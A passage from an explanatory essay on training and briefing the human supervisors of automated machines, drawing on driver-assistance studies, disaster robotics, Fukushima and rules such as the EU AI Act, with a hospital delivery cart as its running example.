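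The effect of a single bad experience may also wear off. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot picking up and putting down objects. Most participants first saw it fail, for example by dropping an object, freezing or choosing the wrong one, and some of them also saw it succeed in the same video. All participants then watched the robot succeed twice. After each video, they bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. The successes restored the robot's perceived reliability, even though it never apologised or explained its failure.

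Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people had worked with a diagnostic aid before it failed, and whether this was its first or second failure. Failures influenced people more strongly than periods when the aid worked well. This is consistent with the video study, because one failure can affect people more than one success and still lose its effect after many successes, and a cart succeeds about 200 times a day. The video study can't be used to decide how often a hospital should repeat its drills, because watching a video and betting on it differs greatly from supervising a machine for months.

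### Better answers and better decisions

People usually know more just after a course, but this poorly predicts what they will do. In *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance*, Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025) tested both what drivers knew and how they drove. They ran two experiments, each with 60 drivers, on driver assistance systems that kept a car in its lane, controlled its distance from the car in front, or did both.

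In the first experiment, every driver learned what the systems do, how to switch them on and off, and where they work badly. One group also answered questions and received feedback, and another had extra lessons on distraction and misplaced trust. In the second experiment, half the drivers learned from videos and half in a real car. Within each half, some only watched a demonstration while others took an active part. All the drivers then drove in a simulator, where they faced situations the systems could not handle reliably.

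Every kind of training improved the drivers' knowledge. Feedback helped most in the first experiment, and lessons in a car helped more than videos in the second. But the researchers found no evidence that any kind of training significantly improved drivers' decisions about when to switch the systems off. Some groups reacted faster or steered better in particular comparisons, but there was no consistent pattern.

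That doesn't show that the training was useless. The first experiment had only 20 people in each group, and the second had about 15. Suppose one course raised the share of drivers who correctly switch off from 50% to 80%. With 20 people in each of two groups and one decision per person, an ordinary statistical test would detect that large improvement only about half the time. The result is still a warning to any hospital that plans to check its training with a quiz.

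Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, had more success. They worked with a system that lets the driver do something else but requires them to take over on request, and they divided 48 new drivers into three groups of 16:

- The *baseline* group learned only how to use the system.
- The *knowledge and attitude* group also discussed real crashes, the system's limits, the effects of distraction and the driver's legal responsibility.
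- The *practice* group received all of this and then practised the steps of a takeover.

Drivers who took either of the fuller courses looked at the road and took over sooner than the baseline group. Practice brought further benefits, including smoother steering, a wider visual search and fewer glances away from the road of more than two seconds. Trust in the system was the same in all three groups, which suggests that the drivers had become more skilful without becoming more suspicious. But the practice group also trained for longer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of practice from that of extra time.

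The trade publication TaxiPoint reports a similar result from the University of Nottingham. After a request to take over, drivers who had only an operating manual kept glancing at their other task for 11.2 seconds on average, compared with 1.8 seconds for drivers with behavioural training. The drivers with only a manual first looked at the road after 21 seconds, compared with 7.3 seconds for the trained drivers. The glancing times differ by a factor of about six, though TaxiPoint describes the difference in attention as almost tenfold.

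These successes don't necessarily conflict with the disappointing result on switching off. In the Hong Kong and Nottingham studies, researchers measured how drivers responded to an alert from the car requesting help. Switching a system off because the conditions don't suit it seems to depend more on the driver noticing those conditions. Training may be better at speeding up a response to an alert than at making people notice a problem without one. If so, it will help the porter least with the flood, which triggers no alert.

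One possible remedy is to teach operators to look for hazards as well as machine faults. *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Safety in SAE Level-2 Vehicles through Hazard Perception* (2024) reports that new drivers took back control better in hazardous traffic when they had hazard training as well as a course on the system's limits. The hospital equivalent would be a lesson, taught in the corridors, on wet floors, closed doors and isolation notices.

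A bare list of limits may even have drawbacks. According to Wang and colleagues, DeGuzman and Donmez found in 2024 that drivers took over faster after a course on their own responsibilities than after one on the system's limits, and that the course on limits reduced interest in using such systems, particularly among beginners. Beggiato's results suggest that this reluctance passes with experience. Either way, the findings favour a briefing that tells the reader what to do about each limit.

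### Exceptions that no course can list

A sceptic can object that training has the same weakness as programming, because the people who write the cart's training course can't foresee every exception any more than its designers could. Porters who have learned about water, glass doors and isolation wards will still meet problems the course didn't cover.

This objection is right about lists, but a course can also teach which information the robot has, which is a much shorter subject than everything that might happen to it. The hospital cart has a stored map, a laser at shin height, a badge reader, messages from the hospital's network, and the current in its motors. A porter who has learned these five sources can work out that the cart won't detect a cable on the floor, a smell of gas or a notice on a door, even if the course never mentioned them. When something unfamiliar happens, he can check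 whether the right action depends on information from outside those sources. If it does, he can't rely on the cart to choose correctly.

This works because the porter has general knowledge that the cart lacks, but he also has to recognise what matters. Someone who doesn't know that a certain infection spreads on wheels won't think to stop a cart leaving the ward, however well he understands its laser. Training also can't help when the cart is alone in a corridor, because someone has to be there to intervene.

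The course can also include practice in being surprised. The Air France crew had practised for unreliable airspeed, but only with advance notice. If drills are predictable, porters may learn only when to expect them, so a trainer should run them unannounced, use failures that weren't in the briefing, and sometimes run an exercise in which nothing is wrong.

The evidence for this second idea is weak. The spacecraft experiment in effect tested whether training on one kind of failure helps with another, and found that it didn't. Zhang, Kim and Brennan saw hints, which they call inconclusive, that video training might improve decisions across a wider range of situations, while training in a car might help most in situations like those in the lessons. A hospital could test its own course by keeping several kinds of failure out of the lessons and using only those in the final exercise. If the trained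 porters did no better than untrained ones, that would show that the drills teach responses to particular failures rather than general readiness.

### Limits on the screen

People forget what they learn, so it helps if the interface also reflects the machine's limits, as Clarke wanted. He also urged designers to treat the human activities around a computer, such as reading its dials or making decisions from its output, as part of the system, which would make the cart's screen as much a safety component as its brakes.

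The cart has not measured enough to justify a green "Route clear" on its screen. A more accurate message would be "No obstacle at shin height. Floor not checked for water." The screen could also show the date of the map, when the cart last received a network message, and where it will wait if it loses contact. All of these help a porter judge whether to believe the rest of the display.

Murphy sets similar requirements for robots at disasters. People should be able to see what the robot is doing, though not necessarily how. The automation should cover the entire task, not only the easy part, and it should indicate whether it will succeed, including its expected rates of false alarms and misses. In her experience, operators turn off automation that is unreliable or unpredictable, so if they can't see a robot's limits, they may lose the benefit of its abilities as well.

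One of Murphy's examples comes from the 2015 floods on the Blanco River in Texas, when 21 people were missing along about five miles of river. Volunteers with drones took more pictures than anyone could easily examine, and image-recognition software was supposed to help find the missing people. Murphy reports that the software didn't work across seasons because the vegetation looked different. Even a line on the screen such as "Tested on summer vegetation" would have helped searchers in February judge how far to trust it.

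People soon stop noticing a warning that is always on the screen, much as they stop heeding an alarm that is nearly always false. The hospital could show the message about water only when it is useful, for example while cleaners are at work or after somebody reports a leak. It could also give the porter a small decision to make at the start of each shift, such as confirming which corridors are dry and which wards are closed. That would follow Clarke's advice to keep people using their own expertise, and it would give the cart information it has no sensor for. But a screen can display only the limits its designers know about, so tacit assumptions will be missing from it, just as they are missing from the manual.

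### Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan. Robots seemed ideal for the response because radiation kept people out of parts of the buildings. Shinji Kawatsuma of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency later told a robotics workshop that his team had robots but was poorly prepared to use them. Alan Winfield, a British roboticist who heard the talk, reported it in *Don't build robots, build robot systems* (Robohub, 2013).

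According to Winfield, the team mostly lacked things other than the robots themselves: procedures for using them in an emergency, vehicles to carry them along roads full of debris and traffic, and arrangements with the other emergency services. Above all, it needed operators with enough training and practice to guide the robots through whatever they met. Kawatsuma, whose advice became the article's title, stressed that a robot system has to include a training programme for its operators.

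Murphy applies her list of changes to Fukushima. The robot in her example already existed, but its mission, its surroundings and its operators' surroundings all differed from the usual ones. The operators also had to cope with jet lag, stress, protective clothing and a major aftershock. She pictures an operator's capacity as a circle. Perception, the task and teamwork each take up part of it, and errors become more likely when their combined demands exceed it. A new mission increases these demands, and an emergency also shrinks the circle because people are tired and afraid. She therefore considers trying something new during an emergency the worst case.

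This affects how operators should train as well as how much. An operator who has only steered a robot in a quiet laboratory hasn't practised steering it in thick gloves while somebody shouts over the radio. The hospital can hold a drill at three in the morning, with the network switched off and one porter fewer than usual, even though it can't simulate a nuclear accident.

Murphy also claims in the slides that unstructured surroundings effectively double an operator's mental workload, and that two people are nine times as effective as one. The slides give no data for these figures, so they are best read as a strong recommendation not to send an operator out alone. Kawatsuma's judgement is also one experienced person's testimony, and nobody knows how much more the robots would have achieved with better-trained operators. The judgement is still persuasive, because people who work with robots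 have little reason to exaggerate their own lack of preparation.

### What the rules require

Several laws and standards now deal with the people who supervise automated machines, but two are narrower than their names suggest. ISO 10218 is an international safety standard for industrial robots, such as welding arms, so it would not cover the hospital cart. Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

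| Rule | What it asks for | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | In the original wording, organisations that supply or use AI take measures to give their staff enough understanding of it | Since 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk systems design them so that the people in charge can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, overrule them and stop them | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
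| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | The same dates |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Makers inform users of the remaining risks and say whether they need special training | From 20 January 2027 |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Makers and installers supply the information that people need to use the robot safely | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
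| US Directive 3000.09 | Training ensures that operators and commanders understand what a weapon's automation can and can't do in realistic conditions | Current version issued in January 2023 |
| US airline training rules | Pilots practise flying by hand without reliable airspeed and recovering from a full stall | Airlines had to comply by March 2019 |

The two later dates for the AI Act come from amendments that took effect in July 2026. The earlier of the two applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and the later one applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A delivery cart isn't automatically high-risk, so the hospital has to find out how the maker has classified it. It should also check the current wording of Article 4, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to move the duty to promote AI literacy from organisations to governments.

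For machines that move around by themselves, the Machinery Regulation goes beyond training. If such a machine needs a supervisor, it must send that person information about its movements and any dangers that call for intervention, and let them stop it remotely. Clarke wanted something similar from an interface. The US weapons directive likewise requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on what the system is doing.

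Aviation has the most specific guidance on what training should contain. The exercises in the airline rules cover much of what the Air France pilots had lacked. In 2022 the US Federal Aviation Administration also advised airlines to give pilots regular opportunities to fly by hand, which directly addresses Bainbridge's worry about lost skills. For automated cars, by contrast, Wang and colleagues find no widely agreed standards for training users. After several fatal crashes, however, China's Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines in 2025 that require carmakers to run training programmes.

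Outside aviation, these rules cover whether operators are trained much more than what the training achieves. Under Article 14, the people in charge of a high-risk system should remain aware that they may rely on it too much. All the students in the spacecraft experiment had received a similar warning, but most of those who received only that warning overlooked the first fault that the aid missed.

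A hospital could probably meet many of these duties with a good manual and a signed attendance list. It would learn more by laying a sheet of shiny plastic across a corridor and recording whether anybody presses the cart's red stop button before a standby engineer has to. If staff stop the cart in all 30 of 30 tests, the upper bound on their failure rate is about 10% by the 3/n rule. To support a claim of less than 1%, the hospital would need 300 tests without a miss.
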